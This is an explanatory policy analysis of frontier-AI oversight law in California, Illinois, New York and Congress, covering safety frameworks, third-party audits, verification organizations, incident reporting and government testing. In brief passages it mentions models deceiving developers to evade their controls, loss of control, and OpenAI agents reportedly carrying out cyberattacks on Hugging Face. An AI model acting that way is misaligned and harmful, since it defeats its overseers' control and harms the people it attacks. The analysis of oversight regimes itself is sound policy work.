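The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Risk from information that people could easily find elsewhere does not count.

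### What a large developer must publish

The framework must describe how the company decides that a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. It must also describe the company's approach to having third parties assess risks and safeguards. The company sets its own thresholds. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

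A large developer must also follow its framework, and the Attorney General can sue if it does not. That makes the framework stronger than a voluntary pledge, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little. A lab breaks the law if it commits to outside testing of every model and then skips one, but not if its framework said only that it "may" use outside testers.

The company must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report, which can be part of the system card, summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

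A company could lawfully report that outside evaluators were not involved at all. If they were involved, the company does not have to name them, say who paid them, describe their access or report any disagreement. It also does not have to disclose the tasks, the number of attempts or the excluded runs. The lab in the invented example could publish its score and add that nobody outside the company had tested the model.

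If that lab had dropped ten tasks because the model could do them, the Attorney General might call the report misleading. But the Act exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a lab that sincerely regarded those runs as debugging would have a defence.

Companies can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. No independent party has to check the redactions. The Act also doesn't give any agency the power to demand evaluation records, which the AI Office has, though the Attorney General could probably obtain them in a lawsuit.

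In 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described amendments to the bill that would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The requirement would have started in 2030, to give the new audit industry time to grow, but the final Act leaves it out. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without robust third-party verification the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. That seems right for faults that a published summary doesn't show. Anyone can check whether a company has posted a framework, but usually only someone with internal access can tell whether the company followed it.

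### What goes to the state in confidence

Labs often use their newest models internally before releasing them. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses, and are exempt from the state's public records law.

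Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. From 2027, the office will produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents.

The law defines an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model counts only if the model uses it to get around the developer's controls, it happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and it shows materially greater catastrophic risk. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Newsom later asked experts whether to extend the definition to loss-of-control incidents like this one, which suggests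 that the current wording may not cover them.

The Act also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A lab cannot punish them for telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a breach of the Act, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an internal channel for anonymous reports and give whoever made a report monthly updates. These protections could help expose a badly run evaluation, but they do not cover outside evaluators under contract, who may have seen the same problem.

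The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company that only just counts as large, that is 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with a maximum of at least 3% under the EU's AI Act.

### OpenAI's document for two legal systems

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026, serves both as the company's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework under the EU Code. OpenAI uses "systemic risk" to mean both California's catastrophic risks and Europe's systemic risks. Much of the rest of the wording comes from one jurisdiction or the other:

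| Wording in OpenAI's framework | Origin | Role in the original rules |
|---|---|---|
| "Technical and organizational protocols" | California | Part of the definition of a frontier AI framework |
| More than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of damage in a single incident | California | The scale of harm in a catastrophic risk |
| Conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it | California | Part of the definition of catastrophic risk |
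| "Circumventing oversight mechanisms" | California | A risk from internal use that the framework must address |
| "Critical safety incident" | California | An event that the developer must report to the state |
| "Harmful manipulation" | Europe | One of the four risks that every signatory must assess |
| "Risk tiers" and "safety margins" | Europe | The lab's own risk levels and its allowance for error |
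| "Model Report" | Europe | The report to the AI Office, which OpenAI equates with California's transparency report |
| "Similarly safe or safer" | Europe | A ground for exemption from some of the Code's duties |

The two vocabularies sometimes appear in one definition. OpenAI uses the Code's wording to describe loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, then adds California's list of crimes. However, California counts both deaths and serious injuries towards the figure of 50, while OpenAI mentions only deaths. OpenAI gives that figure as an example of severe harm, so it has not necessarily excluded injuries, but someone who read only OpenAI's document would think the law is narrower than it is.

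OpenAI writes that it "may solicit" input from external experts, who may include independent evaluators. This statement probably satisfies California's requirement to describe an approach to using third parties, and it would be almost impossible to breach. OpenAI made a stronger promise of outside evaluation by signing the EU Code. It uses one framework for both jurisdictions, but that promise is not in the framework, so California cannot enforce it.

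OpenAI also has a separate Preparedness Framework, which describes its approach to severe risks, including practices that go beyond its legal duties. California penalises a large developer for breaking its own "frontier AI framework", and OpenAI uses that label for the governance document. If OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, the Attorney General would have to argue that this document also fits the legal definition, or that the promise was misleading.

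The framework does commit OpenAI to some useful practices. OpenAI treats the results of one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out. If it did the same with the inconclusive result in the invented example, it would probably add the safeguards.

### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, originally offered companies protection from lawsuits. Under the March 2025 version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the Attorney General would designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. A company sued over an injury or property damage could defeat the claim by showing that the model had a certificate at the time, unless the claim was for intentional misconduct. The company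 would have had the same defence whether the certifier had tested the model thoroughly or overlooked the ten dropped hacking tasks.

The committee objected that immunity weakens the incentive to take care and leaves injured people to bear losses they did not cause. The bill set no threshold for a certifier's independence from the AI industry, and applicants would have audited their own independence. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, believed that only a handful of organisations, including itself, were qualified to become certifiers. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which usually represent opposite sides in lawsuits, both opposed the bill.

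A later version offered weaker protection. According to the legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), certification would have created a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care. A court would have assumed the company had been careful unless the injured person proved otherwise.

The January 2026 version of SB 813 had no legal shield. It would have set up a state commission to designate "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). In June, McNerney and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan announced that they were amending SB 813 and her AB 1405 to work together, MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reported. By July, the commission's job would include writing minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards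 for companies that wanted to go well beyond it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) called IVOs "super-auditors" because they would be able to assess companies against the advanced standards.

The final law has no commission and no separate advanced standards. A court hearing a claim for harm can treat a company's audit under a standard identified through SB 813 as relevant but not conclusive evidence. The company could present the audit as a sign that it took care, and the injured person could point to anything the auditor missed.

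### Who can become a verification organization

Under the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency, which oversees several state departments, chooses and supervises IVOs. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must at least consider whether each applicant can assess AI risks, has staff with enough technical expertise and manages its conflicts of interest.

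An IVO may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The IVO must be operationally and managerially independent of the company and reach its conclusions free of the company's control. As under the EU Code, it is hard to judge the independence of a group that gets much of its income from one lab, and the law lets the agency decide how much financial dependence is too much.

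SB 813 also leaves unclear whether it covers groups that only test models. It defines an IVO as an AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who audits the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Testing a model's hacking skill does not obviously fit this definition. But under another clause, an IVO need not audit legal compliance to register. Unless the agency settles this when it writes its criteria, some of the people best able to test a model may not qualify.

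The agency must develop procedures for suspending or removing an IVO that take account of conflicts of interest, false statements, poor documentation, failures to follow standards and cybersecurity lapses. Each IVO must also submit an annual report to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than a year after its designation. The report covers its methods, relevant changes in its governance or funding, and changes to the information in its application. It does not have to include findings about any model, so the state could know how an IVO works without seeing whether it did a particular assessment well.

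Companies can still release models without hiring an IVO. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls SB 813 a "voluntary flexible framework". The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives the agency a year from then to develop the criteria. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, Newsom's executive order of 18 September shortened that period, and the agency must now publish the application requirements and criteria by 1 May 2027.

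### The registry of auditors

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone not on a public register from offering, selling or conducting an audit of the controls that a company needs to comply with California law. The rule would probably cover an audit of whether a lab followed its SB 53 framework, but probably not a new set of hacking tests. The executive order directs the agency to finish the main work on the register by 1 December 2027, but the ban still starts in 2029.

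Registering as an auditor looks easy. Under the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), applicants provide contact details, a list of the California laws they audit under, any certifications they hold, and a description of the standards and procedures they use. The law does not require an exam or minimum experience, but the people assigned to each audit must together have the skills to do it. The state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

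The conflict rules are more specific than those in SB 813. An auditor cannot take on an audit if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though reasonable payment for the audit does not count as such a tie. It cannot audit systems or controls that it materially helped to design or run. It also cannot assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit while working for the company in the previous 12 months. Someone who had just left OpenAI's image-generation team could therefore audit the company's hacking safeguards, provided that no other tie impaired their independence.

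An individual auditor cannot seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. Earlier versions of the bill extended this ban for 12 months afterwards, but the final law would let an auditor sign a favourable report and join the company days later. Uuk proposed a similar 12-month ban for the European Commission's experts.

AB 1405 sets stronger requirements for what an audit report must contain. The auditor must give the results and the documentation behind them, suggest remedies for any deficiencies where appropriate, and state whether the company followed its internal safety protocols within the scope of the audit. The report must also list anything within that scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in evidence or access. For example, an auditor who asked for the logs of ten missing tasks and did not get them should report that. The auditor must keep the report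 and supporting documentation for at least ten years.

The auditor gives its report only to the company, and AB 1405 does not require either of them to publish it. Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond, and refer the case to the Attorney General. These powers will be hard to use against a careless audit if only the company and the auditor have read the report. The auditor's own staff are the most likely to notice the carelessness, and AB 1405 protects them from retaliation if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer is breaking the rules.

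AB 1405 treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards as meeting its independence rules, and also its reporting rules if the report covers the required subjects. The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. This avoids making accounting firms follow two sets of rules, but it leaves the board to judge complaints about audits that may depend on how well someone understands an AI model.

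The scheme could be expensive for small auditors. The Government Operations Agency put the cost of the 2025 version at $5–10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If registration fees had to cover the full cost and 50 auditors registered, the average fee would be $100,000–200,000 a year. The law only caps the fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme, so the state could set them lower.

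California still has no general requirement for labs to undergo a third-party audit. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* contrasts this with Illinois, whose new law requires frontier developers to undergo one every year.

### The expert group's proposals

Newsom's September order also convened experts to advise on changes to these laws. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), the experts were to consider requiring frontier labs to accept a designated IVO on site for regular audits and evaluations. Another proposal was to have the labs' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments verified under standards that an IVO considered adequate.

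The group published its report on 18 November. Its members were Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, the academics Gillian Hadfield and Rob Reich, and Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), which carried the governor's announcement, says the experts want the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies and to require independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. The state would therefore decide, at least in outline, what counts as an adequate audit, and IVOs would apply its standards. The announcement does not mention placing reviewers inside the labs.

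The group also proposes that the state license IVOs and be able to revoke the licence of one that lacks independence or technical expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. It suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that they could keep working with them. If the state chose the auditor, a lab could no longer replace one that had criticised it, but officials would need enough expertise to match auditors to the work.

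Labs would apparently still pay the fees, because the group proposes a surcharge on the fees to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. Jefferson Public Radio reported that Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, would rather have companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool. She compares the present arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. Anthropic has also endorsed pooled funding.

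Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, which can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worries more about companies testing for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent it. California's current rules would do little to prevent either problem, since a lab can choose a narrow audit or none at all.

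The group also recommends cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. That protection could cover outside evaluators, depending on how legislators define a contractor. The recommendations would also let state officials order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model if its developer refused to act.

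None of this is law yet. The report came out the same week Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. Legislators can introduce bills starting 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, rather than Newsom, will probably decide whether to sign them.

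## Illinois, New York and Congress: required audits and licensed auditors

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires an annual audit by an outsider. California dropped a regular outside audit from SB 53. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois audit as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. Two texts drafted in Congress in 2026 would go further by having the federal government license private assessors, and both would override state laws.

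### The annual audit in Illinois

SB 315 defines large frontier developers the same way SB 53 does. These companies must file a disclosure statement with the state from 1 January 2027, but they do not have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor until a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each company it covers to hire an auditor every year to check whether the company complied with the Act's main section. That section covers the framework, the transparency report for each new model, the summaries of risk from internal use and the ban on misleading statements. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first public reports may not appear until late 2028 or even 2029.

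The auditor does not have to test any models, but must report whether the company "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. In the invented example, the auditor could confirm that the lab had fixed its 40% threshold in advance, as it had promised in its framework, without asking whether 40 hacking tasks were enough. The ten dropped tasks would count as a deviation only if the framework had a rule about dropping tasks, or if leaving them out made the published results misleading.

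The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. These materials should include the test logs if the company's framework includes commitments about testing. But the company can require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits make sense for material that would help someone build a weapon, but they may leave the auditor without a copy of the evidence if the findings are later challenged.

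Neither the company nor the auditor may have a "financial interest" in the other, a phrase the Act doesn't define. It presumably means shares, loans and similar ties, because the Act allows the company to pay the auditor as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. A firm that gets most of its income from one lab could therefore probably audit that lab. Unlike California's registry law, the Act sets no waiting period for former employees, but the report must name everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest.

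Illinois does not license or register auditors, but it requires them to follow generally accepted auditing standards and to have experience employing or contracting with people who know about frontier model safety. An accounting firm could meet the experience requirement by hiring a few specialists.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. This is much better than California's registry law, under which the report may never leave the company. But the company makes the redactions, and the Act entitles officials only to the redacted version, even when they ask for the report. The company must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, and for five years afterward.

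The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, whose audit rules match the enacted text, allows only the Attorney General to sue. A company that fails to have an audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A critical audit report is not itself a violation, but it would give the Attorney General evidence that nobody outside the company would otherwise have. The Act has no penalties for careless auditors and no procedure for disqualifying them.

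### The recording duty that New York repealed

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it. The original version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), required large developers to record their tests and results "as and when reasonably possible" and in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. Developers had to keep this information for as long as the model was in use, plus five years.

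Of the American laws described here, this one came closest to requiring a full evaluation record. But the duty covered only tests that the developer used in an assessment, so a lab could have argued that discarded runs were exempt. It also might not have covered transcripts, since someone can repeat a procedure without seeing what the model did the first time.

The amendments that Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 removed this duty by repealing the whole article and replacing it with one modelled on California's law. The remaining retention rule in the New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a company to keep for five years any information it redacts from its published documents. The rule does not cover test settings that a lab never put in such a document.

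The amendments also removed a ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

Hochul had complained that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That criticism is fair for a ban on "unreasonable" risk, but less so for the recording duty, because a regulator can check whether an outsider has enough information to repeat a test.

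From 1 January 2027, large developers in New York will have much the same duties as those SB 53 imposes in California, including publishing a framework, transparency reports and regular summaries of risks from internal use. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles catastrophic risk. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. As in California, a company can comply without using outside evaluators, and the Act does not require an audit.

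A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers, will administer the Act and can write rules under it. The office might be able to require better test records through those rules, although a company might argue that the legislature removed that duty on purpose.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. They had not formally introduced it when DLA Piper published *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) the next day. According to Digital Policy Alert's *House of Representatives members released discussion draft* (2026), the draft required licences for IVOs, the kind of private assessor that SB 813 recognises in California.

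AI Tool Briefing's *Great American AI Act* (2026), a summary for software buyers and a weaker source than a legal analysis, reports that CAISI would have issued the licences and that the IVOs would have audited the largest labs twice a year, with access to their records, staff and systems. A licensing role for CAISI is at least plausible, since the opening part of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) includes a section on CAISI.

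The draft also covered the workforce, education and research, and would have let the federal government override state AI regulation for three years, as Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Many observers thought the draft unlikely to pass committee or the House, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026).

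In July, Obernolte followed the June draft with a narrower bill that deals only with frontier AI, H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It keeps IVOs and the phrase "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", both of which the June draft defined, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

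The FRONTIER Act would create two kinds of review. The first is an annual compliance audit, in language that repeats much of the Illinois Act almost word for word. The second is a continuing assessment by a licensed IVO, which only the very largest companies would need:

| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
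| Main question | Did the company meet its framework and reporting duties? | Did the company follow its framework? | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? |
| Reviewer | A competent third party with no financial interest | A competent third party with no financial interest | A federally licensed IVO |
| Frequency | Every year | Every year | At least every six months |
| Access | Materials | Materials, records, staff and systems | Materials, records, staff and systems |
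| First to get the report | The company | The company | The company and the government, simultaneously |
| Maximum penalty for the company | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million per violation, per day | $1 million per violation, per day |

The spending test would cover a well-funded start-up with modest sales, which the Illinois threshold misses. A company that went 30 days without a required audit could owe up to $30 million in daily penalties.

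### How the licensed assessors would work

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. Applicants would submit a plan describing their methods, benchmarks, staff and subcontractors. To grant a license, the Under Secretary would have to find the applicant independent of the AI industry and every part of its plan adequate. Further regulations would require IVOs to report their funding sources. The bill leaves the details to these regulations, including whether an IVO that earned half its income from OpenAI would count as independent.

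The assessments could take years to start. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by the end of June. If the Under Secretary then licensed the first IVO able to take a client at the end of 2027, the largest labs would have until the end of 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until mid-2029. If no qualified IVO ever applied, the duty would never take effect.

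The IVO's job is broader than an auditor's. It would assess the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, including for models the company uses only internally. It could therefore criticise the lab in the invented example for relying on 40 tasks, even if the lab had followed its framework exactly.

The bill does not explicitly require an IVO to test a model, but it guarantees access to the company's systems, and an IVO could pay a specialist organisation to do part of the work. The licensing plan must also be adequate to ensure that the models reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation, which would be hard to do from documents alone. But the Under Secretary would set the minimum requirements for assessments, and could decide that checking the lab's own tests was enough.

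The bill considers risk mitigation acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. One way to read this is as a comparison of expected values:

*B* > *p* × *H*

where *B* is the anticipated benefit, *p* the probability of a catastrophe and *H* the harm it would cause. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $20 billion and might contribute to a catastrophe costing $500 billion. It would pass if the probability were below 4%. The lab's hacking test cannot provide that probability. It estimates how many tasks the model can solve, and someone would still have to estimate how many attackers would use it and how often they would succeed. Two competent IVOs could look at the same evaluation record and disagree about whether the risk was 1% or 10%. The company would also have every reason to give a high estimate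 of the benefits.

The bill has more careful rules on access and disagreement. An IVO must describe any material limits on what it could see, so it should report any missing logs. The company has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will respond to any recommended corrections. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether that response is adequate, and the opinion goes to the Under Secretary. If the IVO concludes that new information invalidates an earlier finding, it must report that within a week.

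A company must publish each assessment report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. State and federal officials who think the company has removed too much can ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions. The Under Secretary and the US Attorney General, but not officials in Illinois, can get the full report and its supporting materials. The company and the IVO must both keep these for at least five years.

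### Liability and orders to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would protect the IVO from lawsuits, whereas the early version of SB 813 would have protected the certified companies. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for a death or serious physical injury caused by its wilful misconduct. The claimant would need clear and convincing evidence, and the claim would fail if the IVO had followed its obligations under the bill and the government's rules. However badly the IVO had done its work, it could not be sued by a business that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack.

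There is a reasonable case for giving IVOs some protection from liability, because a small nonprofit could not pay damages for a billion-dollar disaster and few insurers would want to insure one. Without protection, the only willing IVOs might be large firms that hedged every finding. But this bill removes nearly all the financial risk of being careless, and it has no civil penalty for an IVO, even one that knowingly misrepresents its findings. Apart from general laws against lying to the federal government, the main sanction would be losing its licence.

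The Under Secretary's licensing rules must allow an IVO's licence to be revoked if models it verified turn out to lack acceptable risk mitigation. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the company had failed to act. This gives IVOs a strong reason to put criticism in writing, but it might also encourage them to list many minor recommendations to protect themselves later. The Under Secretary could check an IVO's work more directly by ordering an extra assessment to reproduce its findings.

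An IVO could not block a release, and the bill does not require a company to get anyone's approval first. The company would have to respond to the IVO's recommendations. The bill does not require it to follow them, although the Under Secretary's rules might. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then order the company to stop or limit the development, release or internal use of the model. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and the company could request a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. The company could challenge a final order in federal court in Washington, but before a final order it could generally bring only constitutional claims. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful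 violation could lead to ten years in prison.

Much would depend on the meaning of "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of large-scale harm. Read literally, this requires only that the risk exist now, even if the disaster itself is not close. A court might well demand more before letting the Secretary shut down a company's main product. The bill would also make the Secretary's orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

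### What would happen to the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and incident reporting. This override of state law has no end date, unlike the three-year override in the June draft. States could still regulate companies that use AI, protect children, set rules for their own purchases of AI and enforce general laws that do not target AI developers.

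The Illinois audit clearly falls within the second area, and most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act falls within the first and third. The meaning of "new" is less clear. The ban on enforcing such laws suggests that Congress intends to displace existing ones, but a state could argue that duties already in force are not new. California's auditor registry might remain enforceable either way, because it imposes duties mainly on auditors.

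If the bill does displace existing laws, SB 53's framework rules could stop applying months before the federal ones begin. The override has no delay, but the federal duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor would start up to a year after enactment.

Illinois has prepared for a federal law that does not override SB 315. The state's emergency management agency can designate federal rules that include equivalent audits, and a company that complies with those rules is then treated as complying with SB 315. New York has a similar arrangement, but only for incident reports.

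### Private assessors or a government tester

The FRONTIER Act relies on private IVOs for regular assessments and does not mention CAISI. This would spare the government from having to hire dozens of scarce specialists on civil-service pay. Several IVOs with different methods might also catch faults that a single public tester would miss.

But each lab would still choose its IVO and presumably pay it, and the bill wouldn't stop a lab from replacing an IVO that criticised it. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether IVOs were independent and whether there were enough of them. These reports could reveal a pattern of lenient assessments, but probably only after several years.

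A lab could not replace a government tester, which could also use classified information about attackers. But a government tester would have its own conflicts, since the Commerce Department has an interest in the success of American AI companies and its leaders answer to the president. A lab on bad terms with the White House could reasonably worry about unfair treatment, and the public could worry just as much that a lab on good terms would be treated leniently. The most convincing arrangement would probably use private assessors for continuous work and have government staff repeat a sample of their tests. The bill's extra assessments are close to this, but an IVO would carry them out instead of government staff.

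Anthropic's legislative proposal would let the government block a model's release, while OpenAI's would give it an advisory role. The difference would matter most when the evidence was mixed. If an official evaluator scored a model at 45% on the hacking test and the lab had scored it at 30%, the government could hold back the model under Anthropic's proposal until someone explained the gap. Under OpenAI's, the lab could consider the evaluator's result and still release the model.

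An advisory role limits the damage when the evaluator is wrong. A binding but mistaken finding could keep a useful model off the market for months, and a government that can block releases might use that power for reasons unrelated to safety. But the labs that most need checking are also the most likely to ignore advice. The FRONTIER Act falls between the two proposals. It would let the government stop a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and a disputed test result would rarely be enough to establish one.

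Accountants have objected that an audit is weak without records made when the audited work was done, and this applies to both public and private reviewers. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with invoices and bank statements from the time of the transactions. If a lab writes down its reasons for dropping ten tasks from an evaluation only when the auditor asks, the auditor can check whether the explanation is plausible but not whether it was the real reason.

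New York's original recording duty would have partly solved this problem. SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act both require companies to keep the reviewers' reports for years, but neither explicitly requires a lab to log its tests as it runs them. The Under Secretary could add a logging duty to the federal minimum requirements for frameworks. In Illinois, a lab could promise in its framework to keep complete logs, and its auditor would then have to check that it did. But a lab that expected its logs to be embarrassing would be unlikely to make that promise.

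## Government testers in the United States, Britain and China

The largest labs give their unreleased models to government testers in the United States and Britain under voluntary agreements, though no law in either country requires it. In China, a company that offers a generative AI service to the public must register it and submit a security assessment. The company can carry out the assessment itself, and most of it concerns forbidden content.

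### How the institutes get the models

CAISI signed its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that it had already renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes the five companies as every major American frontier lab, which leaves out Meta.

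The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Labs often provide versions with reduced or no safeguards. A tester with such a version could have found that refusals were keeping the model in the invented example below the lab's threshold.

Staff from other agencies can join the tests, and the agreements allow for work in classified settings. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST also mentions "information-sharing" but does not say whether labs must share the records of their own tests. CAISI could therefore run a better hacking test than the lab's and never learn that the lab had dropped ten tasks from its version.

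NIST's announcement does not specify what CAISI may publish or mention any power to delay a release, so a lab could apparently release a model immediately after receiving a worrying result. UK AISI is in a similar position, since OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both institutes as voluntary.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump postponed signing a broader order on 21 May 2026, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders, and said he disliked "certain aspects" of it (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The version he signed on 2 June gives the government up to 30 days with a model, down from 90 in the earlier draft (eWeek, *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*).

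Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, several departments develop classified benchmarks for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A lab can ask whether a model it is developing qualifies. If it does, the lab can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, whom the government helps to choose. The release to partners may come some time before the public launch.

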